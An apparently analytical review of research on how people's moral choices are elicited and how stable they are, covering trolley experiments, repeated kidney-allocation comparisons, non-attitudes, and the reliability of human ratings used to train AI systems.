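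An AI can influence moral answers without any such incentive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 dilemmas adapted from the trolley problem. A control group answered alone. Another group answered on a video call with six actors posing as participants, who all gave the same scripted answers. The rest heard answers from what they believed was an AI but was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. For some, the "AI" only stated its choice, and for others it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning, such as an appeal to minimising harm. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against generally accepted moral norms.

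The study measured conformity on an index where a lower score means more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. Giving reasons made the AI significantly more influential, and its effect was then not significantly different from that of a unanimous group of six people.

Participants also wrote down each answer privately after saying it aloud. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the human group mostly changed what people said, whereas the AI's reasoning changed what they thought. This is plausible, but participants wrote their answers straight after speaking, and the study didn't test whether the change lasted. With only about 40 people in each condition, it could also have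 missed a moderate difference between the AI and the human group.

Participants could not always tell how much the AI had affected them. One said the AI had given "something of a hint" but the decision had been entirely their own. So a system can't rely on asking people whether it has swayed them. It should at least get their answer before offering any view or argument. Even then, what the question mentions has some influence. A kidney allocation question that lists years of life and waiting time prompts people to compare the two and perhaps forget other factors.

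### Do people do what they say?

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical.

The best-known test with a trolley-style dilemma is in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018). Students rated the options in ten hypothetical dilemmas, and one or two weeks later 192 of them came to a laboratory. There they saw a cage of five mice and a cage with a single mouse, both wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of the scene and said whether they would press the button.

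Sixteen percent of the students who faced live mice left the button alone, while 34% of those who imagined the mice said they would leave it alone. The two groups were made up of different students, so the experiment doesn't show how many individuals would have acted against their own answer, but the gap is large enough that some probably would have.

Students' answers to the ten earlier dilemmas predicted the imagined choice but not the real one. For the imagined mice, each extra point on the five-point scale of approval for sacrificing one to save several multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14, which would raise the share who said they would press from 66% to about 81%. For the live mice, each point multiplied the odds by 1.35, which would raise the share who pressed from 84% to about 88%, but this effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Students who approved more of sacrificing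 the one did, however, feel less doubt and discomfort when they made the real choice.

One of the four published commentaries on the experiment pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ, and a direct test found no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said that the study had too few participants for that test. It is also unclear how real the "real" dilemma seemed to the students. On average, they said afterwards that they had been 55% certain no shock would come, although excluding the most sceptical did not change the results. Finally, the earlier dilemmas asked how morally appropriate each option was, not what the student would do, so part of any mismatch may be a problem with premise 1.

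Later studies found a weak link between hypothetical answers and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn and other colleagues had 794 participants choose between letting two people receive a painful shock, this time a real one, and redirecting it to a third person. The abstract describes hypothetical answers as moderately predictive of the real choices. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

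Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested trolley problems with money at stake instead of lives. In each scenario, 301 participants decided whether to divert a trolley that would otherwise destroy other participants' $1 bonuses. The same people had answered life-and-death trolley questions four or five years earlier. Even after that gap, those who had always chosen the smaller loss in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely to do so again with money. But when there were bonuses on both tracks, so that somebody had to lose, the difference was only 7 points and could have been due to chance. The hypothetical answers were therefore least useful for predicting choices in the scenarios closest to hard cases, though the $1 stakes limit what the study can show about people's morals.

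On this evidence, answers to hypothetical cases improve predictions a little but are a poor guide to what a particular person will do. The real choice isn't necessarily better evidence of the person's values, because a student with 20 seconds to act and an experimenter in the room may do something they would reject on reflection. But Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge hypothetical cases because they have no experience of anything similar, or may answer in a way that makes them look good. A system that predicts conduct should rely on the real choice, but one that acts for an unconscious patient first has to determine why the real and hypothetical choices differ.

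Hypothetical and real choices sometimes differ because the real case contains something the imagined one left out. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) found that a known effect of the agent's role on moral judgements reversed when a trolley problem was moved to a more familiar setting, even though both versions were hypothetical. In the study with human shocks, participants faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Their values need not have changed, because by the second round some of the people at risk had already been hurt. A learner that had stored only "one person rather than two" would have predicted their second choice wrongly, but one that had also recorded a concern for fairness might have got it right.

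### "I would shout a warning"

Some people won't choose between the options. When asked whether to divert the trolley, they say they would shout a warning to the people on the track. Researchers usually add that nobody can hear the warning, then repeat the question until they get a choice.

There are good reasons to record the first reply. In a real emergency, looking for a way to save everyone is the right thing to do, and someone who does so in a hypothetical case is taking it seriously as a moral problem. The reply also shows that the person prefers a third option to the two on offer, and it may show that they find the case unbelievable. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* supports the idea that realism matters, since participants found dilemmas based on historical events less absurd than trolley problems, spent longer on them and took them more seriously.

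The case against replying "I would shout" to the trolley problem is that it answers a different question. Similarly, a pupil asked to work out how long three men take to dig a ditch learns nothing by objecting that they might stop for lunch. The trolley problem excludes the easy ways out so that the answer will show how a person ranks the remaining options, and a person with either ranking could say "I would shout." The person may also be avoiding an answer they would be embarrassed to give.

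A learner can use both arguments by keeping the person's first reply and then asking again with the loophole closed. If the person now chooses, the learner has a ranking of the two options and evidence that the person would rather have neither. If the person still refuses, they may have no ranking to report, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example of choosing between two countries.

Discarding refusals can also distort the results. Suppose 40 people out of 100 choose patient A, 30 choose B and 30 refuse. Without the refusals, A wins with 57%. But if everyone who refused would lean towards B when pressed, B would win with 60%. The Bradley-Terry model hides the problem because its two probabilities must add up to 1, leaving no room for "neither".

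Refusals are harder to record when doing nothing is one of the options. In the study with human shocks, one participant who did nothing explained that fate had decided who sat where and that they "did not want to be responsible". Researchers running a trolley experiment would traditionally read that inaction as a principled objection to harming one person for the sake of others, but the participant described it as declining to choose.

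## Whether people give the same answer again

Premise 3 is that the person would give the same answer if a researcher asked again. Surveys of moral choices almost always ask each question only once, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, so they can't show whether this is true. To test it, researchers must give the same person exactly the same case on different days and count how often the answer changes.

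### Measuring stability

Response stability is the share of repeated askings on which a person gives their own most frequent answer:

response stability = (times the person gave their most frequent answer) / (times the person answered the question)

Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten scores 0.8. With two patients to choose from, nobody can score below 0.5, and asking only a few times makes people look more consistent than they are. A person who tossed a coin every time would average 0.66 over six askings and 0.59 over twenty, because one patient is usually chosen more often by chance.

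The score also ignores the order of the answers. AAAAABBBBB and ABABABABAB both score 0.5, though the first looks like a change of mind and the second like indecision.

Model stability draws on all of a person's answers, not just the repeated ones. A researcher fits one model to the answers from one session and another to the answers from a different session, then has both models predict choices between thousands of new pairs of patients. Two models will agree on some pairs by luck, so the formula subtracts that:

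model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the models agree on 80% of the pairs and each picks patient A half the time. They would agree on 50% by chance, so model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 means identical predictions.

A person's answers to the same case can change even when the weight they give each factor does not. For example, someone who finds two patients nearly equal may keep switching between them while weighing years of life and waiting time just as before.

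### How often answers change

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the 19 and 52 who answered at least 300 questions. Participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the features in a new order and the two patients sometimes switching sides of the screen, so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

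In the second study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% of the time. The abstract says that people changed their answers to controversial cases 10 to 18% of the time across both studies, but the figures for individual cases are between 10 and 14%. Consistency varied a lot between people. On the least stable pair, 20 people always gave the same answer, while a few split their answers almost evenly.

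Accidental clicks probably don't explain the changed answers. After each choice in the second study, a window showed which patient was about to get the kidney and let participants go back, which they did less than 2% of the time. The closeness of the two patients' fitted scores predicted stability better than the number of features on which they differed. One of the uncontroversial pairs differed on five features, as did all three controversial pairs, yet its stability was 99%.

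Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with more people and more features. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three of five sessions, typically about two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in each session and varied in how much their features conflicted. In the easiest pair, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In one of the hardest, patient A had waited longer, could work more hours and had no criminal record, while patient B had more children, more years to gain and drank less. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the features conflicted.

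Results are similar for trolley-style dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge six cases in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and then judge them again about a week later. They answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On average, 14% of judgements crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The judgements that crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of these changes were more than slight shifts across the midpoint.

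The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, which is no worse than for many other moral questions. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared such dilemmas with two questionnaires about moral judgements and found them about equally stable. But a correlation mostly reflects whether people keep their place relative to others, so it can't show how many would reverse a particular answer.

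Developers who train AI systems on people's choices face the same problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, the typical annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated, although rating similar prompts is not a true repeat.

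### What a changed answer does not prove

Suppose a person chooses patient A with a fixed probability p every time they see a case. Asked twice, they will answer A then B with probability p(1 − p), and B then A with the same probability. The chance that the two answers differ is therefore

2p(1 − p)

In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the least stable case had an average stability of p = 0.858. At that value, the chance that two answers from the same person differ is 2 × 0.858 × 0.142 = 0.24. A learner that asked twice would therefore get contradictory answers about a quarter of the time, even though nothing about the person had changed.

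The figure is a little lower for a whole group because the average of 0.858 includes both people who never change their answer and people who change it often. Given the spread that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers from a randomly chosen participant would differ about 20% of the time.

The formula also helps in comparing studies. In the kidney study, 14% of answers departed from the person's usual one, whereas in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of judgements reversed between two askings. A reversal rate of 14% corresponds to a p of about 0.92, so judgements about the dilemmas were probably more stable than answers to the controversial kidney cases. If the people comparing AI responses had only two possible answers, agreement of 68% would correspond to a p of 0.8, but this is only a rough conversion because they could also answer "about the same".

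A shift in the person's weights would leave a different pattern. Take the kidney case from earlier, where A would gain 20 years and has waited 1, and B would gain 10 and has waited 7. Suppose the person starts with weights of 0.5 for each year of life and 1 for each year of waiting:

- score(A) = 0.5 × 20 + 1 × 1 = 11
- score(B) = 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 7 = 12

So P(A) is 0.27. Between two sessions, the person comes to care half as much about waiting, so its weight falls to 0.5. The scores become 10.5 and 8.5, and P(A) rises to 0.88. Two answers from before the shift differ 39% of the time, and two from after it differ 21% of the time, but one from before and one from after differ 68% of the time. If p were fixed, two answers would be equally likely to differ whether they came from the same afternoon or from different weeks.

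If the person now gives less weight to waiting time, they would also favour the patient who had waited longer less than before in other questions. Random wavering would not move their answers consistently in one direction.

### Signs of noise and signs of drift

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round to see whether the changes lasted. If someone has reached a new view after thinking again, their third answer should usually match their second. But someone who gives answer A with a fixed probability p has an even chance of switching again after any switch. A-then-B and B-then-A are equally likely for them, so their latest answer is as likely to be their unusual one as their usual one. If p is 0.92, that person would switch only about 8% of the time after giving two matching answers.

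Most of the reversals looked more like noise than responses to new reasons. The odds of a later reversal were about five times as high for people who had already reversed the same judgement between the first two rounds. While 16% of participants said that thinking about the cases or discussing them had changed their mind about at least one, these people accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse their judgements. This doesn't rule out real changes of mind, since people don't always know why their answer has changed.

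The kidney studies contain some evidence of drift. Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to a person's answers agreed less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but fixed noise would produce none. For the least stable participants, models trained on the first, third or fourth session also made more mistakes the further ahead they had to predict. The second session showed the same trend, but it was not quite significant.

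Boerstler and colleagues' evidence that people change how they decide is less convincing. They fitted a separate model to each session and found that, in the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs on average. To see how much of the disagreement came from the fitting, they invented a chooser who always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on down a fixed list. Models of this consistent chooser agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, so more than half of the apparent instability could be due to fitting a model to about 60 answers.

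Boerstler and colleagues attribute the remaining 9-point gap to people changing their decision process. But the invented chooser always answers consistently, whereas a person with fixed weights may sometimes give the less likely answer. That would also make the data noisier and the fitted models disagree more. A fairer comparison would use an invented chooser that is as inconsistent on hard cases as real participants are.

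Two models of the same person agreed only about 6 percentage points more than models of two different people did. The real difference is probably larger, because the same-person models were each built from a single session, while the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise.

### Choosing to be inconsistent

Even a fixed p doesn't have to come from mistakes. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, describe three explanations for why a person changes answers: their preferences vary, their preferences are stable but they make mistakes, or they want to randomise. In one of their experiments, participants chose between gambles and were told that the same question would be asked several times in a row, so forgetting can't explain why 71% gave different answers. They did so almost only on questions where neither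 option was clearly better. They thought for a long time about the first repetition and hardly at all about the rest, as if carrying out a plan.

Some people also leave a choice to chance when it affects someone else. Agranov and Ortoleva cite an experiment in which participants could take €7.50 for themselves, take €5 and give a stranger €5, or let a coin decide between the two. About a third chose the coin.

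Someone who thinks two kidney patients have equally good claims might alternate between them when asked repeatedly, for the same reason each time. Boerstler and colleagues accept that such a person's strategy is stable even though the answers aren't. A learner that treated each answer as a preference plus a mistake would correctly predict how often the person chooses each patient but give the wrong explanation for those choices. The kidney studies in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) allow for this possibility by studying indecision itself instead of assuming that every participant strictly prefers one patient.

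### Why slow answers were less stable

Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' second study took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For the three controversial pairs, these departures averaged 11.4, 13.7 and 12.4 seconds, compared with 10.0, 9.1 and 9.1 seconds for the usual answers. Keswani and colleagues also found that slower answers were associated with lower stability. If thinking longer made people's answers less stable, that would be a problem for a system designed to elicit reasoned answers.

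If the person finds the options nearly equal, that would explain both the slowness and the inconsistency. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes models in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches the threshold for one option, and then chooses that option. The evidence takes longer to reach a threshold when the options are nearly equal than when one is much better, and the noise has more influence on which option the person chooses.

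In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) showed how easily response times can mislead researchers. They had 25 people make 70 choices between dividing money selfishly and dividing it generously. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. This difference, which might suggest that selfishness is intuitive and generosity takes deliberation, disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred the chosen option. People were slower when they chose against their usual tendency, whether that tendency was selfish or generous. In another experiment, they varied how much a contribution to the group was worth, and could reproduce, remove or reverse the link between speed and selfishness.

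The kidney data probably has the same problem. Participants who never change their answer contribute only usual answers to the comparison, so every departure from a usual answer comes from someone who wavered. These people may have been slow whichever patient they chose, because they found the case hard.

Keswani and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and a modest link between response time and instability remained. However, their measure of difficulty, the gap between fitted scores, is rough. Their least stable participants also answered faster than another unstable group, which doesn't fit the idea that deliberation causes instability. To test that idea, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to think for longer and see whether their answers changed more often.

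### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on each measure of stability. They also measured how complex each person's fitted model was, using the shares of importance s₁ to s₈ that the model gave to the eight patient features:

complexity = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + s₈ ln s₈)

This is 0 if a single feature decides everything and about 2.08 if all eight count equally.

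| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Started with simple models, which became simpler |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started with more complex models, which became simpler |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Relied on many features throughout |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Relied on the most features, with large shifts in their importance |

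The shifts in the last group are hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues report that the shifts grew strongly from session to session, but their measure was a running total of squared changes, which can't go down. Models fitted to noisy answers would also give the features different importance each time, even if the person's weights were fixed. The group's total was high compared with other people's, which could mean either that these participants kept revising their priorities or that they answered more erratically.

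Instability made people harder to predict. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were less stable on both measures than for people who were more stable on both. The difference was only 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

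Some of these errors are unavoidable. If a person chooses A 85.8% of the time when asked the same question, even a model that does the best it can by always predicting A will be wrong about 14% of the time. So a high error rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model's account of the person's values is wrong.

Developers sometimes handle unstable answers by discarding weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people often reversed slight preferences, so it used only comparisons in which someone had called one response much better. This makes the test less noisy but leaves out the hard cases, which are often the most informative.

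### Tired, settled or persuaded

Many of the steadier participants relied more on a single feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. After dozens of comparisons, people may have been tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, and no longer needed the other features. Their later answers are worse evidence of their values if they were tired, but better evidence if they had settled on a view.

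A participant might instead have changed their mind about a particular feature. For example, someone who at first counted criminal convictions against a patient might decide that hospitals shouldn't punish people. Their model would also become simpler, because it would no longer include convictions.

Three people might all start by considering years of life, waiting time and convictions, and all end up choosing whoever would gain the most years. One might be tired, another might have found the other features unimportant, and the third might have concluded that considering them is unfair. If they make the same choices, any model trained only on those choices will represent them identically. Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

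That is true of the data they had, but a different experiment could separate some of the explanations without asking people for their reasons. Tired people should consider more features again after a rest, while people who have settled on a view or changed their mind should not. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the length of sessions. This would be hard to do with one person, because a single session gives only about 60 answers, too few to fit a reliable model. It also wouldn't distinguish someone who has stopped caring about convictions from someone who now objects to considering them. The person could say which it was, provided the reason they gave was the real one.

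### Which answer to follow

If the answers vary at random around a stable preference, a system should follow the most frequent answer and give old and new answers equal weight. If the person has changed their mind, it should follow the recent answers, even when the older ones outnumber them. If the person was getting tired, it should give the early answers more weight. And if the person thinks the patients have equal claims, it should not treat either answer as a preference for one patient over the other.

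The order of the answers helps a little in distinguishing a change from luck. Suppose someone has chosen patient A seven times and now chooses B. If they normally choose A 85.8% of the time, they would choose B about 14% of the time anyway, so a single B gives the system little reason to revise its estimate. Three Bs in a row would happen by luck only about 3 times in 1,000. The system should treat that as a sign that something may have changed, although the person might just have been tired for all three.

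A system that only predicts a person's choices can report a probability and wait for more data. One that has to act on the person's behalf should first tell them that their answers have changed and ask why. If the person is unconscious, the system should give more weight to consistent recent answers from separate days than to a single late reversal. An even split over many days gives no good reason to choose either option on the person's behalf.

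## Answers with no settled preference behind them

Premise 4 is that one settled attitude lies behind the answer. When a researcher asks which of two patients should get a kidney, nearly everyone picks one, because they were asked to. But some people who say "patient A" have no opinion. Others form one as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. Still others care a great deal about both patients' claims and have never decided between them. All of these people can answer fluently and give a sensible reason, so a learner that stores only "A" can't tell them apart.

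### People with no opinion

The evidence that people answer questions on which they have no opinion goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he examined what a panel of American voters said about the same policies in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. The 1956 answers also predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion and answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

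Suppose a share s of the panel always gives the same answer and everyone else tosses a coin. Half of the coin-tossers will repeat themselves by luck, so

s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.65

which makes s 0.3. On this reading, 70% of the people who answered had no opinion. But the figure would be the same if everybody had an opinion and expressed it only 77% of the time, perhaps because the questions were vague, as the political scientist Christopher Achen later argued. Two interviews can't separate these explanations, though ten could. If most people were tossing coins, about 30% of the panel would still give the same answer all ten times, compared with about 8% if everyone wavered equally.

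People in Converse's surveys answered more coherently when a question concerned a group they could picture. Answers to two questions about the treatment of Black Americans, one on jobs and housing and the other on schools, had a correlation of 0.57, well above that for any of the 28 pairs of policy questions in Converse's main comparison. Respondents to the kidney question may similarly have firm views about drunk drivers or parents of small children, but none about how many years of waiting should make up for a year of life.

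### Opinions made while answering

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments suggesting that people often form their preferences while being asked about them. Slovic illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires, in which one claims to call pitches as they look, another claims to call them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the third umpire's view is mostly true of preferences.

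The classic evidence is a reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced in three experiments and later repeated on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One pair of bets in the casino, with chips worth 25 cents each, was:

- P bet: 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24
- $ bet: 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5

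Each bet is worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers first chose between them and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. About half chose the P bet, yet 87% of those people put a higher price on the $ bet.

People who answer this way can lose money. Suppose someone prefers the P bet but prices it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 12. An experimenter can sell them the $ bet for 12 chips, let them swap it for the P bet, and then buy the P bet back for 8. The person has then lost 4 chips and has no bet left.

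This seems to happen because people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough downwards, so the 79 chips pull the price up. People who choose give more weight to the chances of winning. When Slovic and colleagues offered prizes that are harder to put a price on, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but such markets may only teach people to give answers that match.

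Slovic points out that nothing in the data justifies treating the gamblers' choices as a better guide to their preferences than the prices they gave, or the reverse. The gamblers did like large prizes and good odds, but how much each counted depended on the form of the question. If the kidney question works the same way, a respondent might choose patient A but give B the higher score when asked to rate each patient's claim out of 100. A learner could still conclude that years of life and waiting time both matter to this person, but it would not know how the person weighs one against the other, and the person may have no settled weighting.

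### Sorting the ratings that train AI systems

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They distinguish four types of response, each with its own symptoms:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and wants to complete the task. The same person's ratings of the same item vary wildly over time.
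- A constructed preference depends on what the person happens to notice. The ratings change when the researcher rewords the item.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or the person's attention to it. The ratings make no sense, or depend on the order of the options.
- A genuine preference survives changes of time and wording, predicts what the person does and fits their related attitudes. It may still be partly unformed.

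To try this out, they took 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI responses, in which one person had given identical responses scores at least 15 points apart at different times. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unformed preference. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, and had presumably not read it carefully both times.

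The proportions depend heavily on how the researchers sorted the cases. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they thought nobody could have one about a greeting. That criterion largely explains why they classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

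In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the reworded version asked how to "maximize reactor power output", so the person may have taken it for an engineering question.

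### What the 18.6% measures

The headline result is that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. "Inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here, because nobody in that dataset rated the same prompt twice. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (variance expected from the same number of their ratings picked at random)

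They interpret a value well below 1 as a sign of a structured preference, and a value near 1 as a sign of a weak or absent one. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

Suppose two people each rate five privacy prompts. One gives all five a 90. The other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because the requests differ in how dangerous they are, and would give the same scores next week. If the variance expected from random picks is 800 for both, the first person's inconsistency is 0 and the second's is 800 / 800 = 1. The measure therefore classifies the more discriminating person as having no clear preference. This could also explain why the "inconsistent" annotators seemed more permissive, since anyone who finds some requests on a dangerous topic harmless will have more varied ratings and a lower average.

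The 18.6% appears to be the sum of two separate counts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 of PluriHarms's 150 prompts when they drew only from the less inconsistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the more inconsistent half. Removing the more inconsistent half therefore changed only about 11% of verdicts. The experiment is good evidence that verdicts on borderline prompts depend on who is on the panel, but poor evidence that the people removed had no preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would lead to a better-trained model.

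### Consistency without a preference, and the reverse

Ghafouri and colleagues say that consistency is necessary for a valid answer but not sufficient. A respondent who wants to finish quickly may always pick the patient who has waited longer, and will look perfectly stable. Another may misread "years waited" as the number of years the patient can still wait, and favour the wrong patient every time. Similarly, one annotator rating "helpfulness" may consistently take it to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

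Slovic describes participants who adjusted pairs of options, such as baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs, until both seemed equally good. When they later had to choose between the matched options, they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important feature, even though they had judged the two equal.

A learner needs consistent verdicts to infer how a person ranks the options, but not to infer what the person values. Someone torn between the two kidney patients may pick A five times and B five times, just like someone who doesn't care and tosses a coin. But the torn person may mention A's extra years and B's long wait every time. This person has two settled values but no settled ranking. A learner that discards the answers as noise loses both values, and may be discarding the people who take the question most seriously.

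To tell people who don't care from people who are torn, a researcher can offer "no opinion" as an answer, or ask whether they would mind if a stranger decided for them. Those who don't care should be happy to let the stranger decide, while those who are torn may mind very much. Both methods are better than counting how often people change their minds.

### One's mother or 1,000 strangers

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) formally model a respondent who is torn. They use "internal pluralism" to mean that one person judges by several priorities, each with its own authority, and may have no way to settle every conflict among them. In their example, a trolley will hit either 1,000 strangers or the respondent's mother, and the respondent wants an automated rule both to save as many people as possible and to protect family.

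For any two options, the model adds up the weighted support that the priorities give to each side, s⁺ and s⁻, without letting them cancel. It then uses two quantities:

- total support: r = s⁺ + s⁻
- lead: κ = s⁺ − s⁻

If r is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If r meets the threshold but the lead is less than a set fraction of r, the person is in conflict. Otherwise, they have a clear preference.

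Suppose the respondent gives saving the most people a weight of 0.45 and protecting family 0.40, and each priority fully supports its side. Then r is 0.85 and the lead, κ, is 0.05. With both thresholds at 0.25, a clear preference would need a lead of at least 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.21, so the respondent is in conflict. Suppose instead that the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and the only relevant priority is a faint dislike of wasting food, with a weight of 0.05. The lead is still 0.05, but r is also 0.05, which is below its threshold, so the respondent is indifferent.

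The Bradley-Terry model uses only the lead of one option over the other. With Flanigan and Si's noise level, it gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62 in both cases. A learner that relies on forced choices would therefore predict the same mild leaning towards saving the strangers as towards saving the sandwich.

Flanigan and Si define the first priority by how often a rule spares the larger group, so two strangers would count for as much as 1,000. Another reasonable definition would count the lives saved, and might clearly favor the strangers. The respondent may never have considered which definition they mean.

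### Priorities that concern a whole rule

Some priorities don't settle a single case on their own. Suppose a rule must distribute two food parcels between two neighbours, one of whom is the respondent's cousin. The respondent cares mostly about equality, with a weight of 0.9, and a little about family, with a weight of 0.1. A researcher asks who should get the first parcel. Equality favours the other neighbour if the cousin is getting the second parcel, and the cousin if not. When the question doesn't say who is getting the second parcel, these two possibilities cancel out, and the respondent chooses the cousin because of the small weight on family. If the researcher asks about the second parcel in the same way, the respondent chooses the cousin again.

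So after two answers of "my cousin", a learner gives the cousin both parcels. On a scale where the best outcome for each priority scores 1, that rule scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Giving each neighbour one parcel scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that in perfectly balanced cases like this, no number of single-case comparisons can reveal how much weight the person gives to equality.

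A less balanced priority does affect the answers, but a learner can misread it. Suppose the respondent cares only about shares, and wants the cousin to get 55% and the neighbour 45%. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences from these targets. It is 0.605 if the neighbour gets both parcels, 0.405 if the cousin does and 0.005 if they get one each. Giving the cousin a parcel therefore reduces the penalty by 0.6 if the other parcel is going to the neighbour, while giving it to the neighbour reduces the penalty by 0.4 if the other is going to the cousin. The respondent leans towards the cousin for both parcels. Their answers are consistent and fit a rule that always favours the cousin, which is far from the near-even split they want.

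The proof assumes that respondents are even-handed about what the rule might do in other cases. Real people probably imagine something more specific, such as that other patients are being treated fairly. A designer can also tell respondents what happens in the other cases, much as the second round of the electric-shock experiment let participants take the first round into account.

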